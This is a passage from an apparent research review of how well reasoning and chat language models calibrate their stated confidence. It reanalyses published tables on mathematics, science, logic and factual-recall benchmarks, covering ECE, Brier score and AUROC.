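Reasoning models are usually better calibrated than chat models when they state their own confidence. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both found lower ECE in reasoning models than in matched chat models on almost every mathematics, science and logic benchmark they tried. It is harder to tell how much of this reflects better confidence, since the reasoning models were also more often right. On competition mathematics, higher accuracy can explain most of the fall in ECE. On science questions, the reasoning models also seem to have become less confident.

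### How the two comparisons work

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their chat counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. They compared R1-Distill-Qwen, Skywork's OR1-Preview and QwQ with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, GLM-Z1 with GLM-4, and EXAONE-Deep with EXAONE-3.5-Instruct. Both EXAONE models come from LG AI Research, where several of the paper's authors work. The sixth comparison was between Qwen3-32B with thinking switched on and off.

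The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two test factual recall rather than reasoning. The other four are the Math and Non-Math subsets of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are difficult multiple-choice exams covering many academic subjects. The researchers used the same prompt to instruct every model to work through the question, assess its confidence step by step, and choose one of ten classes running from "Almost no chance" (0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers added text at the end of their traces to make them do it. Six models on six datasets make 36 settings, and a reasoning model wins a setting only if its ECE, Brier score and AUROC are all better than the chat model's.

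To separate the stages of training, Zeng and colleagues compared a chat model, a distilled model and a distilled model further trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, at both 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter series is the one already described, Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1. The 14-billion-parameter series ends with DeepCoder-14B, whose reinforcement learning used coding problems. They also compared two much larger models, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, but this comparison is less controlled because R1 is not simply V3 with reinforcement learning added.

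Their reasoning benchmarks were 60 AIME problems, the 198 GPQA science questions that are hardest to look up (the Diamond subset), 1,500 SuperGPQA questions and 150 logic puzzles from LiveBench. They ran the AIME problems and the puzzles five times. Each model gave its answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% in the same response. Responses could be up to 32,000 tokens long, about four times the 8,192 that Yoon and colleagues allowed on reasoning problems.

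### Competition mathematics

The gains are largest on AIME. The fifth column of this table is accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest mean confidence consistent with the published numbers.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.87 | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.81 | 0.847 |
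| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.80 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.82 | 0.942 |

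The chat models were wildly overconfident here. Qwen2.5-32B got fewer than one answer in ten right, and its mean confidence must have been at least 0.65. (Underconfident bins can contribute no more to ECE than the share of right answers, 0.097, so mean confidence can't be below 0.752 − 0.097.)

ECE fell from 0.570 in V3 to 0.136 in R1, but the rise in accuracy alone could account for the whole drop. A model that gave 80% confidence on every answer would have an ECE of 0.57 at V3's accuracy and 0.12 at R1's. The published numbers do not prove that confidence stayed the same, because R1's mean confidence could have been as low as 0.54 if it was underconfident throughout, although that would be unusual for a language model. Most likely, both models' average confidence was near 80%, and R1's accuracy was much closer to that figure.

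AUROC gives better evidence that R1's confidence improved. A model that always reported 80% confidence would score 0.50, while V3 scored 0.798 and R1 scored 0.942. A user could discard R1's least confident answers and lose mostly errors.

The AUROC comparison is still tentative. With 60 problems, R1's wrong answers amount to about 19 problems' worth and V3's right answers to about 14, so a few problems could noticeably change either AUROC. The two models also make different errors. R1 fails mainly on problems too hard for a strong solver, and these may be easier to recognise as risky than the problems V3 gets wrong.

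Skywork-OR1 is the table's clearest case of a calibration gain that accuracy can't explain. It was 14 points less accurate than the distilled model its developers started from, but its ECE was lower and its AUROC much higher. Its mean confidence was at most 0.70. If the distilled model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.90, so confidence fell by 0.20 or more after reinforcement learning. The lower accuracy is odd, since Skywork's developers trained it on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues say only that gains in accuracy depend on the task. At 14 billion parameters, by contrast, the reinforcement-learning step raised accuracy by 11 points and cut ECE by 12, so the two changes were nearly equal.

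Zeng and colleagues also report that distillation lowered the area under the precision–recall curve for wrong answers, but this is probably an artefact of the metric. The score is high when a model's low-confidence answers are mostly errors. On AIME it fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for its distilled version, and they suggest that the remaining errors had become harder to tell apart by confidence. However, a model whose confidence is pure noise would score about the same as its error rate, which is 0.90 for the chat model and 0.34 for the distilled one. The chat model was thus 0.06 above the level of noise and the distilled model 0.41 above it, which agrees with the rise in AUROC. The same correction reverses the apparent decline on the other reasoning benchmarks.

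### Science questions and logic puzzles

The pattern holds on the other three benchmarks, though the gains are smaller. The cells below list the 32-billion-parameter models in the order chat, distilled, reinforcement-trained, and the DeepSeek models in the order V3, R1.

| Benchmark | Models | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32 billion | 39.4 → 62.6 → 63.6 | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.603 → 0.798 → 0.790 |
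| GPQA | DeepSeek | 48.5 → 68.7 | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.719 → 0.793 |
| SuperGPQA | 32 billion | 31.2 → 48.1 → 50.4 | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.644 → 0.659 → 0.665 |
| SuperGPQA | DeepSeek | 39.3 → 60.3 | 0.427 → 0.160 | 0.645 → 0.657 |
| LiveBench puzzles | 32 billion | 42.7 → 73.3 → 84.7 | 0.472 → 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.556 → 0.777 → 0.876 |
| LiveBench puzzles | DeepSeek | 50.0 → 89.3 | 0.389 → 0.081 | 0.696 → 0.908 |

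Including the 14-billion-parameter models, distillation lowered ECE and raised AUROC in all eight comparisons with a chat model. Adding reinforcement learning lowered ECE further in all eight comparisons with the distilled model and raised AUROC in six. In the other two, AUROC fell by less than 0.01. Zeng and colleagues point out that calibration also improved on science questions, although DeepCoder was trained on code and Skywork on mathematics.

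A model's mean confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE. Across all eight models and four benchmarks, accuracy ranges from under 10% to 89%, but this limit lies between 75% and 93% in 30 of the 32 cases. The exceptions are Skywork on AIME (70%) and R1 on the puzzles (97%). This is roughly what one would see if all these models had an average confidence of 75% to 90% however hard the test was, and ECE mostly measured how far accuracy fell short of that.

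The DeepSeek pair departs slightly from this pattern on science questions. From V3 to R1, ECE fell by 0.27 on both GPQA and SuperGPQA, while accuracy rose by 0.20 and 0.21 respectively. If V3 was overconfident throughout, R1's mean confidence was at least 0.06 lower on both. In that case, higher accuracy accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement in ECE and lower confidence for the rest.

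On SuperGPQA, R1's ECE was less than half of V3's, but discrimination hardly improved, with an AUROC only 0.01 higher. R1's average confidence on these questions is more trustworthy than V3's, but its confidence scores are little better for finding wrong answers. The benchmark spans 285 graduate disciplines, and many questions may depend on specialised facts that a model can't work out by reasoning.

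### Asking for confidence in a second round

Calibration also depends on how the researcher asks about confidence. Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests with a prompt that asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and with a two-round version in which the model answered first and evaluated its confidence in a second message. Reasoning models had lower ECE than the chat model of the same size in all 60 comparisons, across every prompt and reasoning benchmark.

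The size of the advantage was much less stable. On AIME, the second round cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.752 to 0.289. If its accuracy stayed near 10%, its mean confidence must have dropped to 0.39 or less. The distilled model's ECE fell only from 0.240 to 0.193, so the gap between the two models shrank from 0.51 to 0.10. Much of the chat model's extreme overconfidence on AIME therefore came from having to give an answer and a confidence score in the same response, and a plain follow-up question removed it without any reasoning training.

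This did not work everywhere. V3 still had an ECE of 0.502 on AIME after the second round, and Qwen2.5-32B barely improved on GPQA or the puzzles. The second round also made R1's calibration worse on three of the four benchmarks, most of all on SuperGPQA, where its ECE rose from 0.160 to 0.265.

It also weakens a general claim in Zeng and colleagues' paper, that reinforcement-trained models have the best calibration under all three prompts. With the two-round prompt, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had a lower ECE than DeepCoder on all four reasoning benchmarks, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model had a lower ECE than Skywork on GPQA. The advantage of reasoning models over chat models is robust to the choice of prompt, but the further advantage of reinforcement learning over distillation is less robust.

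### Equal accuracy, different confidence

The tables in Yoon and colleagues help separate confidence from accuracy because some of the paired chat and reasoning models were about equally accurate. The rows below compare three chat models with one reasoning model each, with the chat model's figure first.

| Dataset | Pair | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA Math | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.485 → 0.592 | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.295 → 0.218 | 0.621 → 0.677 |
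| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.609 → 0.669 | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.256 → 0.216 | 0.681 → 0.633 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.343 → 0.571 | 0.336 → 0.205 | 0.345 → 0.261 | 0.590 → 0.645 |
| SuperGPQA Non-Math | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.333 → 0.401 | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.416 → 0.305 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.402 → 0.402 | 0.460 → 0.327 | 0.459 → 0.348 | 0.516 → 0.572 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.238 → 0.309 | 0.494 → 0.396 | 0.441 → 0.385 | 0.567 → 0.542 |
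| MMLU-Pro Math | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.669 → 0.785 | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.170 → 0.121 | 0.806 → 0.842 |
| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.802 → 0.861 | 0.067 → 0.072 | 0.131 → 0.095 | 0.794 → 0.783 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.598 → 0.809 | 0.156 → 0.036 | 0.243 → 0.110 | 0.676 → 0.776 |
| MMLU-Pro Non-Math | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.560 → 0.646 | 0.230 → 0.039 | 0.283 → 0.213 | 0.636 → 0.654 |
| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.637 → 0.669 | 0.250 → 0.124 | 0.282 → 0.222 | 0.626 → 0.648 |
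| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.498 → 0.580 | 0.285 → 0.191 | 0.324 → 0.261 | 0.590 → 0.648 |

The most informative row is GLM on SuperGPQA Non-Math. GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 both got 40.2% of the questions right, yet GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.13 lower and its Brier score 0.11 lower, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. GLM-Z1's mean confidence was at most 0.73, while GLM-4's was at most 0.86. GLM-Z1 was still heavily overconfident, but less so than GLM-4.

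The other Non-Math rows show the same pattern. In all six, ECE fell by more than accuracy rose, sometimes by much more. For R1-Distill on MMLU-Pro Non-Math, ECE fell by 0.19 while accuracy rose by 0.09, and the resulting ECE of 0.039 is about as good as any in these studies. So on questions that mix knowledge with reasoning, higher accuracy at unchanged confidence doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration.

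On the Math subset of MMLU-Pro, by contrast, Qwen2.5 and GLM-4 were already fairly well calibrated, and their reasoning counterparts had very slightly higher ECE. The reasoning models had better Brier scores, but the improvement from 0.170 for Qwen2.5 to 0.121 for R1-Distill mostly reflects more right answers. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy *a* would have a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.221 at Qwen2.5's accuracy and 0.169 at R1-Distill's. Both models beat that reference score by about 0.05.

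By the same reference score, the reasoning models were still weak on SuperGPQA Non-Math. R1-Distill scored 0.305, worse than the 0.240 it would have scored by writing 40% after every answer. Every other reasoning model in the study also did worse on that subset than it would have by stating its average accuracy each time, and their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork's OR1-Preview appear in both studies, which allows a small replication. In the second study, OR1-Preview had higher accuracy and lower ECE and Brier scores than R1-Distill on all four reasoning subsets, but higher AUROC only on the two Non-Math subsets. These results support the finding by Zeng and colleagues that reinforcement learning after distillation lowers ECE, but give only mixed support to the finding that it improves discrimination.

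### The exceptions, and a problem in the tables

In their NeurIPS abstract, Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models in 33 of 36 settings. In the three exceptions they discuss, the chat model had the higher AUROC: GLM-4 on both Math subsets and EXAONE-3.5 on SuperGPQA Non-Math. Their full tables contain a fourth exception on MMLU-Pro Math, where R1-Distill's ECE was 0.105 and Qwen2.5's was 0.094. By the study's own rule, the count is therefore 32 of 36, including 20 of 24 on the reasoning datasets.

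That difference hardly matters by itself. When the researchers resampled one of their factual datasets five times, the standard deviation was about 0.015 for ECE and about 0.02 for AUROC. A model can win or lose a setting by less than that, so the size of the gaps is a better guide than the number of wins.

A more serious problem is that the rows for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical in the preprint's main tables. All 24 numbers, four for each of six datasets, match to three decimal places, which is not credible for two different models. One row was probably copied over the other. The Qwen3 row is more likely to be the copy, because Qwen3's accuracy on one trivia dataset is 76.8% in the main table but was 74.2% in both of Yoon and colleagues' extra tests with other confidence formats.

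If so, the study has five usable reasoning models, which won 26 of 30 settings overall and 16 of 20 on reasoning problems. The general finding still holds, because the error doesn't affect the other five rows. Losing the Qwen3 comparison matters more, because it is the only one on reasoning problems in either study that holds the weights fixed and varies only the thinking. Yoon and colleagues cite it as evidence that the calibration gain comes from the trace rather than some other property of the model. The extra tests include separate Qwen3 figures that favour thinking, but these figures, like the study's other experiments that vary a single model's thinking, cover only factual questions. On reasoning problems, the study therefore cannot separate the effect of the trace from that of the training.

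Where chat models have higher AUROC, Yoon and colleagues attribute it to the multiple-choice format. A chat model tends to report 95% confidence when the answer it works out is among the options, and 85% when it isn't and the model picks the closest one. Because an answer missing from the list is certainly wrong, the model can use the options to detect some of its own errors, and the researchers call the resulting advantage in discrimination unearned.

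The mechanism is plausible, particularly for mathematics, where a calculation either matches an option or doesn't. But it is only a partial explanation, because the reasoning models were given the same options and could have used the same cue. Using only two confidence levels also doesn't raise AUROC by itself, because ties count as half, and a finer scale would do better if its extra distinctions carried real information. The reasoning models' wider spread of confidence must therefore have included some noise on those subsets. For a user who wants to know which exam answers to check, a cue from the options is as useful as any other.

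The explanation implies that the chat models' advantage should disappear on problems without answer options. AIME answers are whole numbers that the model has to produce itself. On AIME, all five reasoning models that Zeng and colleagues tested had an AUROC 0.12 to 0.23 higher than the chat model of the same size.

### Newer models and other measures of confidence

Both studies tested models released by the spring of 2025 and used only verbalized confidence, so the reasoning models' advantage may not extend to every other measure. Welch and colleagues found that, on visual mathematics, the reasoning-trained version of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B discriminated between correct and incorrect answers better than the chat version by sampling agreement but worse by answer-token probability.

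## Do the gains carry over to factual recall?

The gains carry over to fairly easy trivia, but not reliably to obscure facts. Yoon and colleagues found reasoning models better calibrated than chat models on two sets of factual questions, while Zeng and colleagues found small reasoning models worse calibrated on two harder sets. Three models appear in both studies, so most of the conflict must come from the questions and from how each group asked the models for their confidence.

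### What can thinking add to a model's memory?

Without a search tool, a model has to answer factual questions from what it stored in training. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a limit for facts that a model can't infer from general patterns, such as an obscure person's birthday. Let *c* be the question, *A* its right answer, *p̂* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes while thinking and *R̂* its final answer. Because *T* comes entirely from *p̂*, and *R̂* depends only on the question and *T*,

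$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\;I(A;T\mid c)\;\le\;I(A;\hat p\mid c),$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the question has *m* equally likely answers, the chance of error is then at least

$$1-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

If a birthday (*m* = 365) never appeared in the training data, the model has no information about it and must be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks.

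This limit applies to accuracy, not calibration. A model that guessed a date at random and gave it a confidence of 1 in 365 would be perfectly calibrated. Thinking could therefore improve calibration on such questions if the model lowered its confidence after failing to recall the answer.

Many other errors occur when a model has stored a fact but fails to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish these errors from those where the model hasn't stored the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model, without thinking, could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking which band first played at a certain club instead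 of where the band first played.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. With thinking on, these recall failures fell to 11–12%. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Small models have less to recover because they store fewer facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

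In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps by comparing hybrid models with thinking on and off, which kept the weights the same. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 20.6% correctly with thinking off and about 28% with it on. When the researchers replaced each trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was still 26.2%, so much of the gain seems to come from the extra computation rather than the content of the trace.

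Real traces often list facts related to the question, and Gekhman and colleagues found that these help the model reach the answer when they are true. The final answer was right 26.4% of the time when the trace contained at least one false fact, compared with 41.4% when every fact was true. Harder questions explain some of that difference, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question.

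Current models may also not have learned to reason well about facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the cue "think step-by-step" raised the recall of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 points on Natural Questions, two standard sets of factual questions. The same cue did not help on mathematics, perhaps because outcome-based reinforcement learning had already taught the models to reason well about math.

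Factual recall is a good test of calibration for small and medium-sized models because thinking barely changes their accuracy, so a large fall in ECE has to come from better confidence estimates. In frontier models, thinking can raise recall accuracy a lot, and higher accuracy alone can lower ECE.

### Better confidence on trivia

Yoon and colleagues used two factual datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a subset of Natural Questions that excludes ambiguous questions. The table gives the chat model's figure first. The Qwen3 rows come from a variant in which the models stated their confidence with only a phrase such as "Almost certain", because the main results for Qwen3 with thinking on look like a copying error.

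| Dataset | Pair | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.814 → 0.824 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.137 → 0.120 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.715 → 0.687 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.178 → 0.175 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| | Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.717 → 0.742 | 0.169 → 0.079 | 0.213 → 0.147 | 0.673 → 0.778 |
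| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.640 → 0.570 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.511 → 0.452 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |
| | Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.510 → 0.516 | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.376 → 0.271 | 0.600 → 0.710 |

The reasoning models did better on all three scores in every row, and higher accuracy can't be the reason. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1 was only one point more accurate than GLM-4, but its ECE was about a third as large. On NonambigQA, the first three reasoning models were less accurate than their chat counterparts and still had lower ECE. Mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. From the chat model to the reasoning model, this limit fell from 0.81 to 0.69 for the Qwen2.5 pair, from 0.89 to 0.78 for GLM and from 0.81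 to 0.74 for EXAONE. If these models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence fell by the same amounts.

On NonambigQA, thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by less than a point and lowered its ECE by 0.12. Because its thinking and non-thinking modes share the same weights, this is good evidence that the trace itself can improve the calibration of stated confidence on factual questions.

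The reasoning models' confidence was still poor on NonambigQA. R1-Distill's Brier score of 0.241 was barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence in every answer, and EXAONE-Deep's was worse, at 0.289.

The advantage in discrimination is also sensitive to sampling settings. Yoon and colleagues took each model's most likely next token in their main tests, but developers usually recommend some randomness for reasoning models. When the researchers ran R1-Distill with its recommended settings, its ECE remained well below Qwen2.5's, but its AUROC was no longer higher (0.767 versus 0.769 on TriviaQA, and 0.716 versus 0.720 on NonambigQA).

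*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports only minor differences between chat and reasoning models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the science question set SciQ, and suggests that short factual questions need little multi-step reasoning. The comparison averages over all models of each kind, so it could hide a difference between matched pairs.

### Worse confidence on obscure facts

Zeng and colleagues used harder questions, from SimpleQA and FreshQA. A typical SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models got only 5% to 7% of the set right. FreshQA includes questions with false premises.

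On SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.625 in the 14-billion-parameter chat model to 0.719 in the distilled model, and reinforcement learning lowered it only slightly, to 0.705. At 32 billion parameters, it rose from 0.623 to 0.702 after distillation and returned to 0.624 after reinforcement learning. Only the DeepSeek pair improved clearly, from 0.515 in V3 to 0.324 in R1. FreshQA showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

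The ECE leaves out declined questions, and the chat models answered "I don't know" far more often than the reasoning models did, so these comparisons don't cover quite the same questions. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the chat and reasoning models on questions that both had attempted. The last column is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Size | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
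|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | Chat | 12.5% | 0.598 | 0.723 |
| | Distilled | 10.5% | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 10.0% | 0.684 | 0.784 |
| 32 billion | Chat | 17.4% | 0.591 | 0.765 |
| | Distilled | 17.5% | 0.640 | 0.815 |
| | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% | 0.600 | 0.771 |
| DeepSeek | Chat (V3) | 27.5% | 0.496 | 0.771 |
| | Reasoning (R1) | 34.6% | 0.317 | 0.663 |

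A model that gets only 10% or 20% of its answers right is probably overconfident at nearly every confidence level, so its true mean confidence is probably close to the limit. If so, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model was about 0.07 more confident than the chat model and slightly less accurate. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model was equally accurate and about 0.05 more confident, and reinforcement learning removed almost all of that increase.

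R1, by contrast, had an ECE 0.18 lower than V3's. Higher accuracy accounts for 0.07 of that difference and lower confidence for 0.11. Most of the gain therefore came from lower confidence, whereas higher accuracy could explain all of R1's gain on AIME.

### Does the treatment of unanswered questions explain it?

The gains carry over to factual recall only in part. At 14 billion parameters, the distilled model's ECE was 0.094 higher than the chat model's on both SimpleQA and the shared questions. At 32 billion, the gap was 0.079 on SimpleQA and 0.049 on the shared questions, so leaving out declined questions probably exaggerated the harm at that size. The shared questions may also slightly favour the chat models, because they are the ones the chat models chose to answer.

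The questions that only the reasoning models attempted were harder. The four smaller reasoning models got 2% to 4% of them right, and R1 got 11.4%. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.717 on these questions, so its mean confidence was at most 0.75, compared with at most 0.82 on the shared questions. R1's upper limit fell more, from 0.66 on the shared questions to 0.49 on these. R1 thus seems to lower its confidence on harder factual questions more than the smaller model does, although its confidence was still far above its accuracy.

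### Same models, different results

Model size can't explain the conflict between the two studies, since the models they share all have 32 billion parameters. The next table gives both studies' results for the chat model, Qwen2.5-32B, followed by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Besides using their usual ten classes, Yoon and colleagues also had the model write a probability directly, which is closer to the percentage that Zeng and colleagues requested.

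| Questions | Form of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Ten classes | 0.718 → 0.727 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.847 → 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 0.720 → 0.721 | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.915 → 0.905 |
| NonambigQA | Ten classes | 0.517 → 0.491 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.814 → 0.686 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 0.524 → 0.477 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.898 → 0.857 |
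| SimpleQA and FreshQA, attempted by both | Percentage | 0.174 → 0.175 | 0.591 → 0.640 | 0.765 → 0.815 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the models expressed their confidence. When they chose from ten classes, the distilled model's ECE was 0.09 to 0.10 lower than the chat model's. When they wrote a number, its advantage shrank to 0.01 on TriviaQA and disappeared on NonambigQA. The other pairs were similar. With numbers on NonambigQA, the reasoning model's ECE was no better in three of the four pairs, and GLM-Z1's was much worse than GLM-4's (0.306 versus 0.217).

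Discrimination held up much better. When the models stated their confidence as a number, every reasoning model had a higher AUROC than its chat counterpart on both datasets. For the Qwen2.5 pair on NonambigQA, AUROC rose from 0.672 to 0.770. The reasoning models' confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but it was too high overall.

Difficulty probably accounts for much of the rest. Yoon and colleagues observed that R1-Distill rarely gave a confidence below 55%, even with ten classes. A model that never goes below 55% can be well calibrated on TriviaQA, where it is right about 70% of the time, but if it is right 10% of the time, its ECE is at least 0.45. Discrimination was also weaker on the hardest questions, and reasoning training barely changed AUROC on SimpleQA (0.615 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.611 for its distilled version, 0.695 for V3 and 0.705 for R1). On FreshQA,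 however, all five reasoning models had a higher AUROC than the chat model of the same size.

Model size may still matter within each study. Yoon and colleagues found that the reasoning models' advantage in Brier score on NonambigQA grew with model size. Zeng and colleagues found that the harm was greatest at 14 billion parameters and became a benefit in R1. But R1 was also trained with a different recipe, so we can't tell from that comparison whether size is the cause.

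The partial recovery after reinforcement learning also appeared in only one of the two studies. On Yoon and colleagues' questions, OR1-Preview had a slightly higher ECE than the distilled model it came from (0.052 versus 0.042 on TriviaQA, and 0.219 versus 0.195 on NonambigQA). Those differences are close to the noise in the test, so they are only weak evidence against a recovery.

### A second round can reverse R1's advantage

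R1's improvement on SimpleQA depended on giving the answer and the confidence together. When Zeng and colleagues asked for the confidence in a second message, R1's ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while V3's fell slightly, from 0.515 to 0.500. R1 answers nearly every question and got about 30% of SimpleQA right. Mean confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the ECE, so if R1's accuracy stayed the same, the upper limit on its mean confidence rose from about 0.62 to 0.85.

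The second round also widened the gap between the smaller chat and reasoning models on SimpleQA. ECE fell by about 0.11 for the two Qwen2.5 chat models but rose for all four smaller reasoning models. On FreshQA, the second round helped every model except R1, so its effect depends on the questions as well as the model. Zeng and colleagues conclude that large reasoning models are consistently better calibrated on factual questions, but the SimpleQA result contradicts this.

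Yoon and colleagues gave their chat models similar help on the easier questions, including a second round and a prompt to state their confidence after each of four steps. The reasoning models nearly always kept their advantage. One exception was on NonambigQA, where the four-step prompt gave the EXAONE chat model a lower ECE than EXAONE-Deep (0.269 versus 0.288), though the chat model's AUROC was still lower.

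### Frontier models

According to Zeng and colleagues, the 2024 OpenAI paper that introduced SimpleQA found that the reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o and more likely to leave a question unanswered. Small open reasoning models later did not consistently show either advantage.

Zhao and colleagues tested newer models on 800 SimpleQA questions with thinking off and with a small amount of thinking. GPT-5's "off" setting was its minimal effort level, at which it wrote no reasoning tokens on average. The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which had declined more than 80% of questions with it. The last column is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions attempted.

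| Model | Right (% of all questions) | Wrong (% of all questions) | Right (% of attempted questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38 → 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8 → 9 |

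Accuracy changed as Calderon and colleagues' results would predict. Thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy, presumably by helping it recall facts that it had stored but could not otherwise retrieve, and it did not improve the accuracy of the two small Qwen models. Additional thinking beyond that added little accuracy for most of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested.

The last column roughly indicates how well a model chooses which questions to answer. Qwen3-8B is the most interesting case because it got no more questions right with thinking on, but it declined many more, and the share of its attempts that were right doubled. If it had declined at random, that share would have stayed the same. The evidence is thin, though, since 3.8% and 3.3% of 800 questions are about 30 and 26 right answers. GPT-5's much larger gain combines better recall with better choices about when to answer.

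Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more questions with thinking on, and their accuracy on the questions they attempted stayed about the same. The prompt may have contributed to Claude's result, because it also told Claude to use all its thinking tokens when thinking was on.

These results do not show whether frontier models' stated confidence improves, because Zhao, Gekhman, Calderon and their colleagues did not ask the models for it. Recall and stated confidence could still move in different directions, as they did in R1 when the question about confidence came in a second message.

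*CALIBER* (2026) compares stated confidence before and after thinking on SimpleQA, in models trained specifically for good calibration. Before thinking, the 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence was 0.88 both on questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. After thinking, the average fell to 0.53 for correct answers but was still 0.44 for wrong ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two averages grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Ordinary reasoning models have not had this training, so they may not use their traces in the same way.

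## What happens to confidence as thinking gets longer?

Comparisons between chat and reasoning models can't isolate the effect of length, because the models usually differ in their training too. To study length itself, researchers vary how long a single model thinks. Their results seem to contradict each other. Yoon and colleagues found that stated confidence becomes more accurate as a trace goes on, while Mei and colleagues found that models become more overconfident when they think harder. The results differ partly because researchers vary length in five ways, and each holds different things fixed.

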